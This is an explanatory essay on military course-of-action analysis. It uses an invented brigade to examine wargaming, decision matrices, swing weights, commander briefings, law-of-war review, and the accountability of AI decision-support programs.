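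The Army's 2014 manual calls the estimate "largely subjective" and forbids planners to recommend a COA on force ratios alone, because leadership, morale and time in position also matter and are hard to measure. *ST101 5* adds that purely mathematical plans tend to be predictable and so give up surprise. These are fair reasons not to replace judgement with a formula, but they do not address the complaint that two staffs could rule differently on the same fight and have no agreed way to find out which was wrong.

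Umpires have faced this difficulty for two centuries. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, recounts that umpires in early Kriegsspiel, the Prussian war game of the 1820s, settled moves with tables and dice, but by the 1870s many had turned to judgement because the rules were too slow. The U.S. Naval War College's handbook now distinguishes rigid adjudication, which uses set rules and data, from free adjudication, which relies on the umpire's professional judgement. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire may change the result the rules produce. An Army leader who adjusts a calculator's answer is using semi-rigid adjudication, while a leader without a calculator is using free adjudication.

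Epstein measured how much difference this makes by using AI models as umpires. They ruled on 378 moves from nine games, with the dice rolls held constant. When the same model judged the same moves a second time, it changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes under semi-rigid rules and 14 to 16 per cent under free ones. The games were about an AI security incident rather than a battle, and officers may be more or less consistent than the models. Still, a leader with no starting figure would probably be less consistent than one with a calculator. Epstein did not measure which rulings were right, and a calculator with bad scores would give the brigade consistently wrong answers.

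The number of successes also hid most of the changes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the outcomes given by the fixed rules, but the number of successful moves rose by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out. A staff that reports how many engagements North won could similarly miss changes in which ones it won, and it matters a great deal to North whether the brigade loses at the crossroads or in a minor skirmish. Under the 2014 manual, the staff writes down the rationale for each action during the wargame and uses it later to compare COAs. If the staff also records why the leader ruled that Third Battalion would hold, an officer who disagrees can dispute that reasoning.

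None of these estimates affect the finding that the plan used Third Battalion twice. One battalion cannot be in two places at once, whatever the ruling on combat power, and anyone can check the 90 minutes against the 15 and the 45. A wargame can therefore show that a plan is broken much more reliably than it can show that a repaired plan will work.

### How many replies the enemy gets

The repaired version of North has survived only one enemy move, and that test favoured the brigade. According to the 2020 guide, the counteraction in an attack lets friendly forces adjust their earlier moves after seeing the enemy's reply. The enemy cannot then change that reply within the same turn. A real enemy commander who found Third Battalion waiting at the crossroads might go around it off the road, or might have sent a few vehicles ahead to draw it there. The intelligence officer could try these moves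 in another turn, but that would take 30 minutes that the staff does not have.

A computer simulation could try many more replies. The 2020 guide lists simulation alongside the wargame and a simple talk-through by a few key leaders, which is for staffs with very little time. Simulation can test a COA under many conditions and give the commander numbers to consider. For example, the staff could vary the hour at which the enemy reserve leaves and see how late Third Battalion can start before the crossing fails. A program that tracks units properly would also have caught the double use of Third Battalion, without relying on an alert officer with a list. According to the guide, however, few staffs have the tools or people who know how to use them. A later section considers what a program that simulates enemy replies would have to show the commander.

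The dispute about combat power also applies to simulation, because someone has to tell the program how strong each unit is and what happens when units meet. The Dupuy Institute quotes the U.S. Naval War College's point that such analysis is only as valid as the theory of combat behind it. If the scores for Third Battalion are too generous, all ten thousand runs will repeat the mistake, and the resulting percentage will look more reliable than one leader's ruling. That ruling may be just as wrong, but the officers at the map can ask the leader to explain it before the next turn.

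## Comparing plans by criteria and decision matrix

By a quarter past three the staff has wargamed South too. Its column stays hidden behind the ridge until it attacks the bridge at half past nine, and its supplies follow along the same forest tracks, so the brigade does not need to fight for the crossroads. An enemy reserve that drove south would face all three battalions together at the bridge. The leader of the wargame rules that storming the bridge will put two of the brigade's twelve companies out of action under either plan. If the enemy reserve comes, the brigade will lose two more at the crossroads under North, but North takes the bridge four hours sooner.

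In COA comparison, the next step of the MDMP, the staff uses its evaluation criteria to weigh four hours against two companies.

### Defining a criterion

Under the U.S. Army's 2014 manual, a well-defined criterion has five parts: a short title, a definition, a unit of measure, a benchmark and a formula. The benchmark is the value that counts as good, and the formula states whether higher or lower values are better. The 2020 staff guide, *ATP 5-0.2-1*, gives "tempo" as an example, defined as the time the enemy will need to reach a certain line on the map. The benchmark is three hours, and longer is better. Another example is "complexity", the number of changes a plan makes to which units serve under which commander. Its benchmark is seven, and fewer is better.

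Most of the effort in setting a criterion goes into defining it. The guide accepts "mass" as a criterion if it means the number of tanks attacking at the decisive point, but rejects it if it means the number of platoons. The second definition doesn't specify when or where to count the platoons, or whether supply platoons count, so two officers who agree on everything in a plan could still get different numbers.

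A benchmark lets the staff judge a plan on its own, whereas a comparison shows only which plan is better. The guide's benchmark for casualties is 136. If every COA would result in 300 casualties, one would still rank first, and the commander would need to know that even the best plan is bad. The 2014 manual therefore tells staffs to point out when the solutions fall short. A benchmark can come from experience, a past success, an existing condition that people think desirable, or the average of the plans being compared. The Army prefers the average least, since it largely repeats the comparison.

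The brigade commander approved three criteria at half past twelve, all drawn from the mission and the intent. "Time in hand" is the number of hours between taking the bridge and the noon deadline, with a benchmark of two. "Strength left" is the number of companies still fit to fight at noon, with a benchmark of eight. "Simplicity" is the number of battalion moves that must wait for the commander's decision during the operation, with a benchmark of two, and fewer is better. Both plans meet all three benchmarks, so the commander can't use the benchmarks to choose between them.

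### Fixing the criteria before the wargame

The executive officer or chief of staff normally proposes the criteria and their weights during mission analysis, and the commander approves or changes them at the briefing that follows. According to the U.S. Army, developing the criteria this early helps eliminate a source of bias. If the staff chose them after the wargame instead, an officer who had come to prefer North could propose those that favored North, such as arrival time, road quality and the ease of towing broken-down vehicles. Each would be a real advantage, but the comparison would be worthless because an officer who preferred South could have made South win in the same way.

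The brigade also set its criteria before the planning program gave its answer at one o'clock, so nobody can have picked them to agree with it. Marine planners follow a similar order. In Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, a short training script, the commander specifies criteria such as tempo, risk, logistics, political considerations and likely friendly casualties before the wargame.

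Early approval is only a partial safeguard. A commander may already have a favourite plan at half past twelve. Under the 2014 manual, the planning guidance issued around that time can name particular COAs for the staff to examine. The staff may also refine the criteria during COA development, when the plans are starting to take shape.

Fixing the criteria in advance also has a drawback, because the staff cannot then use everything it learns. The wargame showed that North depends on scouts reporting within fifteen minutes that the enemy reserve has moved, and none of the three criteria covers that. The U.S. Army warns problem solvers against introducing new criteria during analysis and lists this among the common faults of written staff studies. The brigade staff can follow this rule and still tell the commander about the dependence on scouts, as a disadvantage of North described in words.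 If the commander thinks the matter deserves its own criterion, the staff can add one openly and show the comparison with and without it.

Criteria are rarely equally important, so the staff often weights them. The Army suggests that the commander or an acknowledged expert first judge in words whether two criteria are equal or whether one is slightly, moderately or strongly favoured. The staff then turns these judgements into numbers from 1 to 4. The format for a staff study requires the writer to explain the weights. A decision matrix has no room for that explanation, so the staff has to supply it separately.

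### The sample matrix

Each staff officer first describes in words the advantages and disadvantages of every COA from the perspective of their own field. The staff may then use any technique that helps, and a common one is the decision matrix. The U.S. Army's 2014 manual gives a sample matrix with two COAs and five criteria. Among the criteria, "fires" means artillery and similar support, "civil control" means keeping order among the population, and "mass" means concentrating force where it matters most.

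| Criterion | Weight | COA 1: rank | COA 1: weighted | COA 2: rank | COA 2: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Manoeuvre | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Fires | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Civil control | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mass | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 8 | 11 | 7 | 10 |

For each criterion, the officer responsible for that field gives the better COA a rank of 1 and the worse one a rank of 2. The staff adds up each COA's ranks, then multiplies each rank by the criterion's weight and adds again. The lower total is better, so COA 2 leads both without weights (7 to 8) and with them (10 to 11).

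Although low numbers are good, a more important criterion should get a higher weight, because the weight multiplies the penalty for coming second. Staffs can easily get this backwards. Schropfer (2016), an Army captain writing in the professional magazine *Army Chemical Review*, explained that they might give an important criterion a small weight to keep its numbers small. (He calls the table a "decision support matrix", a name the Army also uses for the list of decision points that comes out of a wargame.) Suppose that plan A ranks first on the important criterion and second on the unimportant one, and plan B does the reverse, so that they tie at 3. Doubling the weight of the important criterion gives A 4 and B 5, so A wins, as it should. Doubling the weight of the unimportant one instead gives A 5 and B 4, so B wins. Since an April 2016 correction to its instructions on weighting, the Army's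 manual has stated explicitly that more important criteria get higher weights.

Even with the weights the right way round, a small change in the weight on mass can change the sample result. Each extra point of weight adds 1 to the total for COA 1, which ranks first on mass, and 2 to the total for COA 2, which ranks second. Raising the weight from 2 to 3 therefore produces a tie at 12, and at 4, COA 1 wins with the lower total, 13 to 14. All of these weights lie within the Army's range of 1 to 4, so the recommendation depends on whether the commander favours mass "slightly" or "strongly", a distinction few people could confidently make about their own view.

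The manual says the ranks and weights may be "highly subjective" and tells planners to avoid drawing conclusions from a quantitative analysis of subjective weights. It advises that comparing COAs on each criterion is "probably more useful than merely comparing totaled ranks". The commander may still choose a COA that did not rank first.

The manual's own samples show why. Just before the matrix, a sample list gives the advantages and disadvantages of two plans, also labeled COA 1 and COA 2. In the list, COA 1 has limited resources for civil control in one town, while COA 2 can establish it quickly. Yet the matrix ranks COA 1 first on civil control. The manual does not state that the two tables describe the same plans, and they may not. If they do, correcting the ranks would widen COA 2's weighted lead from one point to three. A reader who saw only the matrix could not have noticed the conflict,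 because the matrix gives the ranks without the reasons for them.

Marine Corps University's *6-16 Rank Comparison* teaches the same addition of ranks and claims that it "minimizes perceptual bias and intuitive insight". That seems overstated, because officers still assign every rank by judgement and the matrix makes those judgements harder to see.

### How adding ranks goes wrong

On the brigade's three criteria, North ranks first for time in hand and second for strength left and simplicity. Its total is 5 and South's is 4, so South wins. The totals would be the same if South delayed the brigade by ten minutes instead of four hours, or if North lost one extra company at the crossroads instead of two. The staff defined its criteria in hours and companies, but by using only the ranks it discarded the information it needed about how much the plans differed.

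Weights cannot restore this information, and a large weight can let one criterion decide the result. If the brigade doubles the weight on time in hand, the plans tie at 6. If it triples the weight, North wins by 7 to 8, and no ranking on the other two criteria could change that. In Schropfer's example, four criteria have weights of 6, 3, 2 and 1. Plan A ranks first on the criterion with the highest weight, and plan B ranks first on the others. They tie at 18, and he expects the staff to recommend A because it does better on the most important criterion. If the highest weight is 5 instead, B wins by 16 to 17. His rule is that the highest weight should be at least 1 less than the sum of the others. A staff with three equally weighted criteria breaks this rule if it doubles one weight.

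When only two plans are compared, the plan that ranks first on a criterion weighted more than all the others combined always wins. With three plans, the lighter criteria can sometimes outweigh that criterion, because a plan can rank last on a lighter criterion instead of second and fall a further point behind. It is not always a mistake to let one criterion decide the result, since a commander may care about speed above all else. The staff should then say so plainly, because a matrix with added rows for strength and simplicity would suggest that the staff had weighed them when they could not have affected the result.

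Adding a third COA can reverse the order of the first two. Suppose a staff ranks plans A and B on five equally weighted criteria and chooses the plan with the lowest total. A is better on the first three criteria and B on the last two, so A wins by 7 to 8. Someone then adds plan C, which comes last on the first three criteria and falls between B and A on the other two. A's total rises to 9 while B's stays at 8, so B now wins.

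| Plan | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Criterion 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13 |

B now leads A, with a rank total of 8 to A's 9, although neither plan has changed. Adding C moved A from second place to third on two criteria but left B's ranks unchanged. C is worse than B on every criterion, so a sensible commander would not choose it. In the Borda count, a voting method that also adds up ranks, a candidate with no chance of winning can likewise change who wins.

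This matters because weak third plans are common, at least according to Brender (2025). *Risk-Decision Methodology* describes staffs used to producing one directed COA and two "throwaways". An officer who wanted B to win could add C on purpose, but more often a staff would probably add it just to have a third option on the slide, and never learn that it had changed the recommendation.

Overlapping criteria can also distort the totals. The *ATP 5-0.2-1* guide suggests looking for criteria first in the problem statement, which describes what stands between the unit and its end state, and then in lists such as the principles of war. A brigade staff that did this might add "surprise", measured by how early the attack begins, and "tempo", measured by how early the brigade has crossed. North ranks first on both for the same reason it ranks first on time in hand. North would now win by 7 to 8 instead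 of losing by 5 to 4, because the staff had counted its early arrival three times.

### Measured scores and swing weights

The staff can avoid most of these faults by scoring plans on measured values. For each criterion, it sets a range from the worst to the best value it thinks a workable plan could have. A plan at the bottom of the range scores 0, one at the top scores 1, and one halfway up scores 0.5. For time in hand, the brigade's range runs from zero hours (capture at noon) to eight hours (capture at 4 a.m.).

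The weights then have to fit the ranges. Decision analysts use swing weights, which express the value of moving a criterion from the worst end of its range to the best. The executive officer asks the commander to imagine a plan with the worst result on every criterion. It takes the bridge at noon, leaves four companies fit to fight, and has four moves waiting on the commander's decision. The executive officer then asks which criterion the commander would improve first if only one could go from worst to best. The commander picks strength, and the staff gives it 100. Gaining eight hours seems worth 40 on the same scale, and removing the four waiting moves seems worth 20. In this table, unlike the Army's, a higher total is better.

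| Criterion | Worst to best | Swing weight | North: value | North: points | South: value | South: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength left | 4 to 12 companies | 100 | 8 | 50 | 10 | 75 |
| Time in hand | 0 to 8 hours | 40 | 6 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Simplicity | 4 to 0 waiting moves | 20 | 1 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | | | | 95 | | 105 |

The scores now reflect the size of the differences between plans. If South were only ten minutes slower than North, the difference would be worth less than one point. Adding a third plan also cannot reverse the order of the first two, provided that the staff sets the ranges beforehand and does not change them. If the staff reset the ranges to the best and worst values among the plans being compared, a poor third plan could widen one of the ranges and again reverse the order of the first two.

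Swing weights also turn a vague statement about importance into one that a commander can accept or reject. "Strength matters more than time" has no definite meaning until someone says how much strength and how much time. With the weights in the table, one company is worth 12.5 points and one hour is worth 5, so the commander is treating a company as worth two and a half hours. An officer who thinks that absurd can object to it directly. (A planning program's objective function contains exchange rates of the same kind, whether or not anyone has written them out.)

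The scores above treat every hour as equally valuable, though the first hour before a deadline is surely worth more than the eighth. The staff could use a curve instead of a straight line, but they would have to ask the commander more questions. The method also needs estimates good enough to measure, but the figure of eight companies for North comes from one leader's ruling on a fight at a crossroads.

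### Testing the result

A sensitivity test shows how far an input can move before the recommendation changes. If the brigade staff raise the weight on time in hand, the plans tie at 110 when the weight reaches 60, and North leads above that. In terms of the exchange rate, South is better as long as the commander values a company at more than about an hour and forty minutes. A commander hesitating between weights of 35 and 45 therefore doesn't need to settle on one, because South leads at both.

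The staff should test the estimates in the same way. If Third Battalion did slightly better at the crossroads and North kept nine companies instead of eight, North would score 107.5 and beat South's 105. The dispute over how to calculate combat power could therefore decide the comparison. With half an hour left before the decision, the staff would gain more from reviewing the ruling on the crossroads than from refining the weights.

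The comparison depends even more on what the enemy does. The U.S. Army wants the staff to identify the COA with the highest probability of success against the most likely and the most dangerous enemy COAs, as well as the most important stability task or environmental danger. A single matrix may not show which enemy COA was assumed when the plans were ranked. The brigade wargamed only the most dangerous one, in which the reserve drives south and North trails by 10 points. If the reserve stays in its town, as the intelligence officer expects, North avoids the fight at the crossroads, keeps ten companies, and leads by 15 points with a score of 120.

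Suppose the chance that the reserve comes is *p*. North's average lead is 15(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 15 − 25*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 60 per cent. The intelligence officer puts the chance below half, so North is better on average. But the commander will fight this battle only once, and may reasonably accept a lower average to avoid the worse outcome. The arithmetic does not determine how cautious the commander should be, but it narrows the disagreement between the supporters of North and South to that question and how likely the reserve is to move.

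### Using the main risks as criteria

Even when scores are measured, the staff must decide what to measure. Brender, a retired Army major who has taught the MDMP, proposes basing the criteria on the dangers that could keep the unit from reaching its end state. During mission analysis, planners list these dangers, including enemy forces, difficult terrain and constraints such as a shortage of fuel. They rate each by how likely it is to affect the mission and how severe the effect would be. They then separate risks to the mission, such as arriving late, from risks to the force, which involve losing troops and equipment.

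For each risk, the planners think of as many general ways to counter it as they can. Artillery might suppress enemy air defences, or a deception might draw their attention elsewhere. Different counters lead to different COAs. After the wargame, the staff takes two to four of the highest risks as its evaluation criteria, with at least one risk to the mission and one to the force, and selects the COA that most reduces their weighted total. Brender wants numbers wherever possible. If suppression would stop enemy fire for sixty minutes and deception for thirty, suppression ranks first, but he notes that the commander may want to see the minutes as well as the ranking.

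The method is attractive because every criterion has a visible source. An officer who asks why the staff is counting minutes of air defence fire can find the answer in the list of dangers drawn up in mission analysis. The staff uses the same list to shape the plans and then to judge them, which should also make it less tempting to borrow criteria from a textbook. Brender bases the method on teaching experience and reports no trial of it against the ordinary one.

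This approach gives weaker protection against bias because the planners list and weight the final criteria only after the wargame. They rank the risks early but revise them as intelligence comes in, and they decide how heavily to weight each criterion. Under the Army's manual, the commander approves the criteria before anyone has seen how the plans perform. A staff could combine the two approaches by asking the commander to approve the main risks and their weights at the mission analysis briefing, and recording any later change.

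Brender also insists that risks to the mission always weigh more than risks to the force, since troops and equipment are means to an end. This causes trouble when a staff uses only two criteria, the fewest he allows. If the brigade ranked North and South on lateness and losses alone, North would win with any extra weight on lateness, however many companies it lost. With weights of 2 and 1, North scores 4 and South scores 5, and the lower score wins. Showing the hours late and companies lost helps, but he does not explain how to add hours to companies, a problem that swing weights address.

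The line between risk to the force and risk to the mission is also not always clear. Losing companies is a risk to the force, but this commander's end state is a brigade strong enough to repel a counterattack while the division crosses, so losing too many would also defeat the mission. Whoever decides which heading the losses belong under therefore largely decides between North and South.

Brender advises planners to avoid anything they cannot quantify, such as public sentiment or the enemy's resolve, because combat can affect these only indirectly. The U.S. Army nevertheless wants the chosen COA to leave subordinates room for initiative, put the force in a good position for later operations and provide security for civilians, and a list of risks could miss all three. Brender also states that his method does not address acceptability, the screening test of whether a result is worth what must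 be given up for it. The brigade could therefore follow every step and still have to ask the commander whether four hours are worth two companies.

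## What the commander is told, and who else needs the reasons

By a quarter to four the staff has scored both plans but cannot agree on one, because the better plan depends on whether the enemy reserve leaves its town. The operations officer wants North, because the intelligence officer thinks the reserve will probably stay. The supply officer wants South, because it keeps ten companies fit to fight whether or not the reserve moves. When a staff cannot agree, the U.S. Army's 2014 manual has the executive officer decide which COA to recommend. The executive officer chooses South, and the staff has fifteen minutes to put the case to the colonel.

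### The decision briefing

The left-hand column below gives the manual's contents for a decision briefing, and the right-hand column gives the brigade's version.

| Contents | What the colonel hears |
|---|---|
| Intent of the next two commanders up | The division commander wants the division across the river tomorrow; the corps commander wants it there before fresh enemy troops arrive |
| State of the force | All twelve companies are fit to fight and can leave at midnight |
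| Current intelligence | A small force guards the bridge; the armoured reserve will probably stay in its town |
| COAs considered | North and South |
| Assumptions | The reserve needs ninety minutes to reach the crossroads; the forest tracks stay dry enough for heavy vehicles |
| Results of running estimates | The brigade has enough fuel and ammunition for either plan |
| Summary of the wargame | One turn for each plan, with the reserve driving south; North now keeps Third Battalion in a wood until the colonel decides where to send it |
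| Advantages, disadvantages and risks | North takes the bridge four hours sooner but may lose two more companies; South leaves only two hours to spare |
| Recommendation | South |
| Any significant disagreement | The operations officer prefers North |

The planning program's one-line message would fill the row for the recommendation and no other.

The 2020 staff guide, *ATP 5-0.2-1*, adds the enemy COAs used in the wargame, which for the brigade means only the most dangerous one. The guide calls the matrix "a starting point for dialogue" and tells the staff to remind the commander how they defined each criterion and to show the raw figures beside the scores. As an example of what can go wrong, it gives a comparison of fuel used and casualties that counts one gallon as much as one casualty. A colonel who sees "ten o'clock, ten companies" next to South's score can catch that kind of error.

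The requirement to report disagreement may be the most useful one on the list. The officers differ only over how much to fear an unlikely attack, but a colonel who heard only that the staff recommends South might suppose that nobody could make a good case for North. However, the requirement covers only "significant" disagreement, and the staff judges what is significant. An executive officer who wants a quick approval has a motive to leave out the operations officer's view.

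### What the commander may do

NATO gives the commander four options: accept a COA in full, accept it with changes, merge two or more, or order the staff to develop a new one. If the commander changes a plan or substitutes another, the American manual also requires the staff to wargame the new version and report the results. Even one more round of this would push the colonel past the four o'clock deadline.

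A compromise that merges two plans can be riskier than either original. Suppose the colonel sent two battalions up the main road and one through the forest. The two on the road could still meet the enemy reserve at the crossroads, now without a third battalion to block it, and the one in the forest would still arrive at ten. The staff assumed three battalions on the road when it argued for North and three in the forest when it argued for South, so neither argument supports the merged plan.

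The commander may also overrule both the matrix and the recommendation. According to *ATP 5-0.2-1*, the best COA meets the commander's intent, fits the commander's tolerance for risk and strikes an acceptable balance between the criteria. Only the colonel can decide how much risk to accept. The colonel may also know things that the staff did not take into account. NATO expects commanders to draw on their own estimate and experience as well as the staff's work, and to seek advice from subordinate commanders, who are usually closer to the situation on the ground. For example, the commander of First Battalion may have mentioned an hour ago that the forest tracks are worse than they look on the map.

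This freedom could protect a commander who decides on a whim. To guard against that, NATO doctrine says the commander should explain the reasons for the decision, including why the risks are worth taking. The staff can then tell whether the commander has seen something they missed or has misheard the briefing. When time is very short, the American manual allows a commander to rely more on intuition and experience than on the formal process. The commander may then pick a COA, wargame it mentally and confirm the decision to the staff.

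The colonel chooses North, explaining that the reserve will probably stay where it is and that, if it moves, the scouts' report will leave half an hour to decide where Third Battalion should go. If the scouts cannot get into position by two in the morning, that reasoning fails and the colonel has to reconsider.

The staff's duty was to justify its recommendation of South, and it did so, although the colonel chose North. The colonel's duty is to answer to the division commander for what the brigade does. If North fails, the colonel cannot cite the staff's analysis as a defence, because it favoured South. If the colonel had chosen South, "I followed the recommendation" would still have been a weak answer, because the colonel could have asked for the reasons and rejected them.

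### The battalions and the division

After the decision, the staff sends the battalions another warning order. Under the American manual, it normally contains the mission, the commander's intent, the concept of operations, the main tasks, a timeline and a few other items. The comparison with South is not on the list, so most of the argument for North stays at brigade headquarters unless somebody passes it on.

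Battalion commanders don't need the scores, but they do need the reasons for their own part in the plan. Under NATO's doctrine of mission command, the senior commander sets the purpose and subordinates largely decide how to achieve it. Suppose the radios fail at five in the morning while Third Battalion waits in its wood, and its lookouts see the enemy reserve coming down the road from the town. A battalion commander who knows only the order to wait will probably wait, but one who knows that the battalion is there to protect the crossing, and can see that the assault on the bridge is going well, can move to the crossroads without an order.

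The reasons against South are useful to the battalions too. If a collapsed culvert blocks the main road soon after midnight, the leading battalion's commander may consider a detour along the forest tracks. The colonel rejected South although the tracks were passable and the plan had two hours to spare, so the detour remains possible. Had the colonel rejected South because engineers found the tracks too soft for tanks, the battalion's tanks could bog down there. The battalion commander cannot tell from an order that gives only the chosen route whether the tracks are usable.

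The colonel can check whether the battalions have understood the plan at two later events. In a confirmation briefing, straight after the order, subordinate commanders explain the plan back to the colonel. In a rehearsal, the intelligence officer plays the enemy COA that the colonel selected, and the executive officer goes through the conditions for committing the reserve. A recorder notes any unsolved problem, and the colonel settles it before everyone leaves.

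The division commander also needs reasons, because a commander must get a superior's approval before accepting a risk that might imperil the superior's mission. North carries such a risk, because if the enemy reserve takes and holds the crossroads, the rest of the division cannot use the main road to reach the bridge. The division commander therefore needs to hear how likely the reserve is to move, when the brigade would know it was moving, and what the brigade would do next.

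The division commander may have reason to weigh time against losses differently from the colonel, who treated losing one company as equal to a delay of two and a half hours. If the rest of the division cannot reach the river before noon, taking the bridge at six gains little except a margin for delay. If its leading troops could cross at seven, the early hours matter more than the colonel assumed. The division commander can correct the colonel's trade-off only if the brigade reports it.

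NATO makes this exchange more formal in its larger headquarters. The commander sends the concept of operations to the superior commander, and the staff may start the detailed plan but cannot finalise it until the superior approves the concept. Under the American manual, by contrast, commanders who must decide quickly tell their superiors which COA they have chosen if time allows, but they do not let an opportunity pass because they cannot report it.

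### The legal adviser

Under *ATP 5-0.2-1*, the legal adviser advises the commander on every COA the staff analyses, on subjects including the law of war, the rules of engagement and the treatment of civilians. The brigade's lawyer therefore advises on both North and South. A lawyer who saw only North could say whether its attacks looked lawful, but would find it harder to say whether the brigade had a less harmful way to take the bridge.

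Much of the relevant law comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians. It also forbids any attack that may be expected to cause incidental harm to civilians or their property that would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers call this second rule proportionality. The United States has never ratified the treaty, but it accepts that proportionality and a duty to take feasible precautions bind its forces.

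Under the precautions in Article 57, armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive, and warn civilians beforehand where circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one where they expect an attack to endanger civilians least.

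Suppose a village stands beside the crossroads. The treaty's definition of an attack includes violence used in defence, so these rules apply if Third Battalion blocks the road there and calls for artillery. The legal adviser would want to know how many people are still in the village, what the shells would probably do to them, and whether the battalion could stop the tanks further up the road. Answering these questions requires facts about the plan and its alternatives that a high overall score does not provide.

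Proportionality is more like the pass-or-fail screening of a COA than a weighted criterion. If shelling the village would cause excessive harm, the brigade may not do it, even if the operation saves civilians elsewhere. A planning program that counted civilian deaths as one more term in its objective function could accept more deaths for a faster march, so it would need a separate limit on each attack. That limit is hard to specify because there is no agreed way to determine how many deaths are "excessive" for a given military advantage.

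The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, accepts that computers can help with such judgements. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* of April 2025 reports that commanders in some countries use computerised estimates of civilian casualties as one source when they assess proportionality. But the ICRC holds that a human must make the legal determination. Its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI states that people, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force.

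### What investigators need

Suppose the enemy reserve comes, Third Battalion calls for artillery, and the shells kill thirty villagers. The colonel could not have known that number beforehand, so the law requires an investigator to judge the decision by the information available when the colonel made it.

In 1948 an American military tribunal applied this idea to the German general Lothar Rendulic, who had devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his army. No large-scale pursuit came. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have concluded, from the situation as it appeared to him, that the destruction was necessary.

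A commander's judgement must now be reasonable as well as honest. In 2003, judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops had besieged Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers often call this the "reasonable commander" standard. It protects a commander who was unlucky, but not one who ignored a report that a village was full of civilians.

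An investigator who applies this standard has to reconstruct what the colonel knew at four in the afternoon, and again when the battalion asked for artillery. The running estimates, wargame notes and briefing slides help if they are timestamped and nobody has edited them since. The investigator also needs faithful reasons, meaning the ones on which the decision was actually based. The division commander needs claims that withstand scrutiny to approve North in advance, but a court must also establish what the colonel actually knew before it can convict him of a crime. A good argument written the following week is not evidence of what he knew.

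A planning program makes it harder to judge what information was available to a commander. Suppose the program processed drone images of a crowded village but reported only that North is optimal. The colonel never saw the images, but could perhaps have asked for them. The ICRC's submission implies that the colonel should have looked further. It warns that someone who launches an attack solely on a machine's output is a "human rubber stamp", and says an officer must consider all the information reasonably available, of which the output is only one part. If the program had no way to display the images, the colonel's failure to see them is easier to excuse, but the colonel had less justification for relying on the program.

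### Official principles for AI

*DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Lopez, 2020) announced in February 2020 that the U.S. Defense Department had formally adopted its principles for the ethical development of AI. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed them in a memorandum the following year. Wash100's *DOD Releases Memorandum on Responsible AI; Kathleen Hicks Quoted* lists the principles, which say that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

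The department's 2020 definition of "traceable" comes closest to requiring reasons. Under it, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates, and its methods, data sources and design documents should be open to audit. These requirements apply to the system rather than to any one recommendation. With excellent documentation and trained operators, the brigade's program could meet the definition and still print only "North is optimal". The audit trail would help an investigator but be of little use to a colonel with fifteen minutes.

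The principle's standing in 2026 is uncertain. In January the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, issued an AI strategy in a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. He neither mentioned nor withdrew the 2020 principles. Under the heading "Responsible AI", he called instead for models that give objectively truthful answers and come without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He also ordered the department's chief AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum. One of the strategy's lead projects covers AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", so the new policy extends to programs like the brigade's.

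Nine months later, in October 2026, the principles were still in official use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's auditors, described Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them. A 2022 plan had broken that work into 64 lines of effort, and the auditors found that the chief AI office still had trouble with staffing and coordination across the department. Officials acknowledge that projects do not always follow the guidelines closely, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Hegseth set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute. The principles rest on a secretary's memorandum, so the board could presumably waive rules that derive from them.

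The ICRC's recommendations are more specific, although it calls them preliminary and they do not bind any government. It says developers should design decision-support systems so that users can challenge an output. Users should be able to see how inputs lead to outputs, how much weight the system gives to each dataset and how recent the data are. The display should not show so much information that users stop engaging with it. The ICRC is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine even when other evidence contradicts it, and expects the stress of combat to make this bias worse.

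These recommendations would help the brigade more than the 2020 definition does. A colonel who learned that the program's information on the enemy reserve was two days old would have something specific to challenge. But the recommendations deal mainly with how a program produced its output, and a program could follow them all without ever considering South.

The ICRC also wants developers to record the limits of their testing, including whether they have tried a system only in simulation, and to retest it whenever a modification changes its function or effects. This could conflict with Hegseth's timetable, under which the department should be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove obstacles to speed. Replacing models often would also complicate an inquiry into the shelling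 of the village. If the brigade had changed models since the battle and kept no copy of the old one, the investigator could not rerun the program to see why it had recommended North.

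## Whether staffs do what the manuals require

The invented brigade took less than four hours to develop two workable plans, wargame both and give the colonel the case for each. Army trainers who watch real headquarters often see staffs that skip the wargame, prepare alternatives nobody means to use, or brief figures without conclusions. Psychologists have found that experienced officers tend to choose a plan much earlier than the manual prescribes. If armies plan this way, the seven steps produce fewer justifications than the manuals suggest, and it may be unfair to demand a justification from a machine.

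### What Army trainers see

According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, units had lost much of their ability to plan in detail over the previous decade. They often skipped whole steps when time was short, and most trainers thought this was the wrong way to save time.

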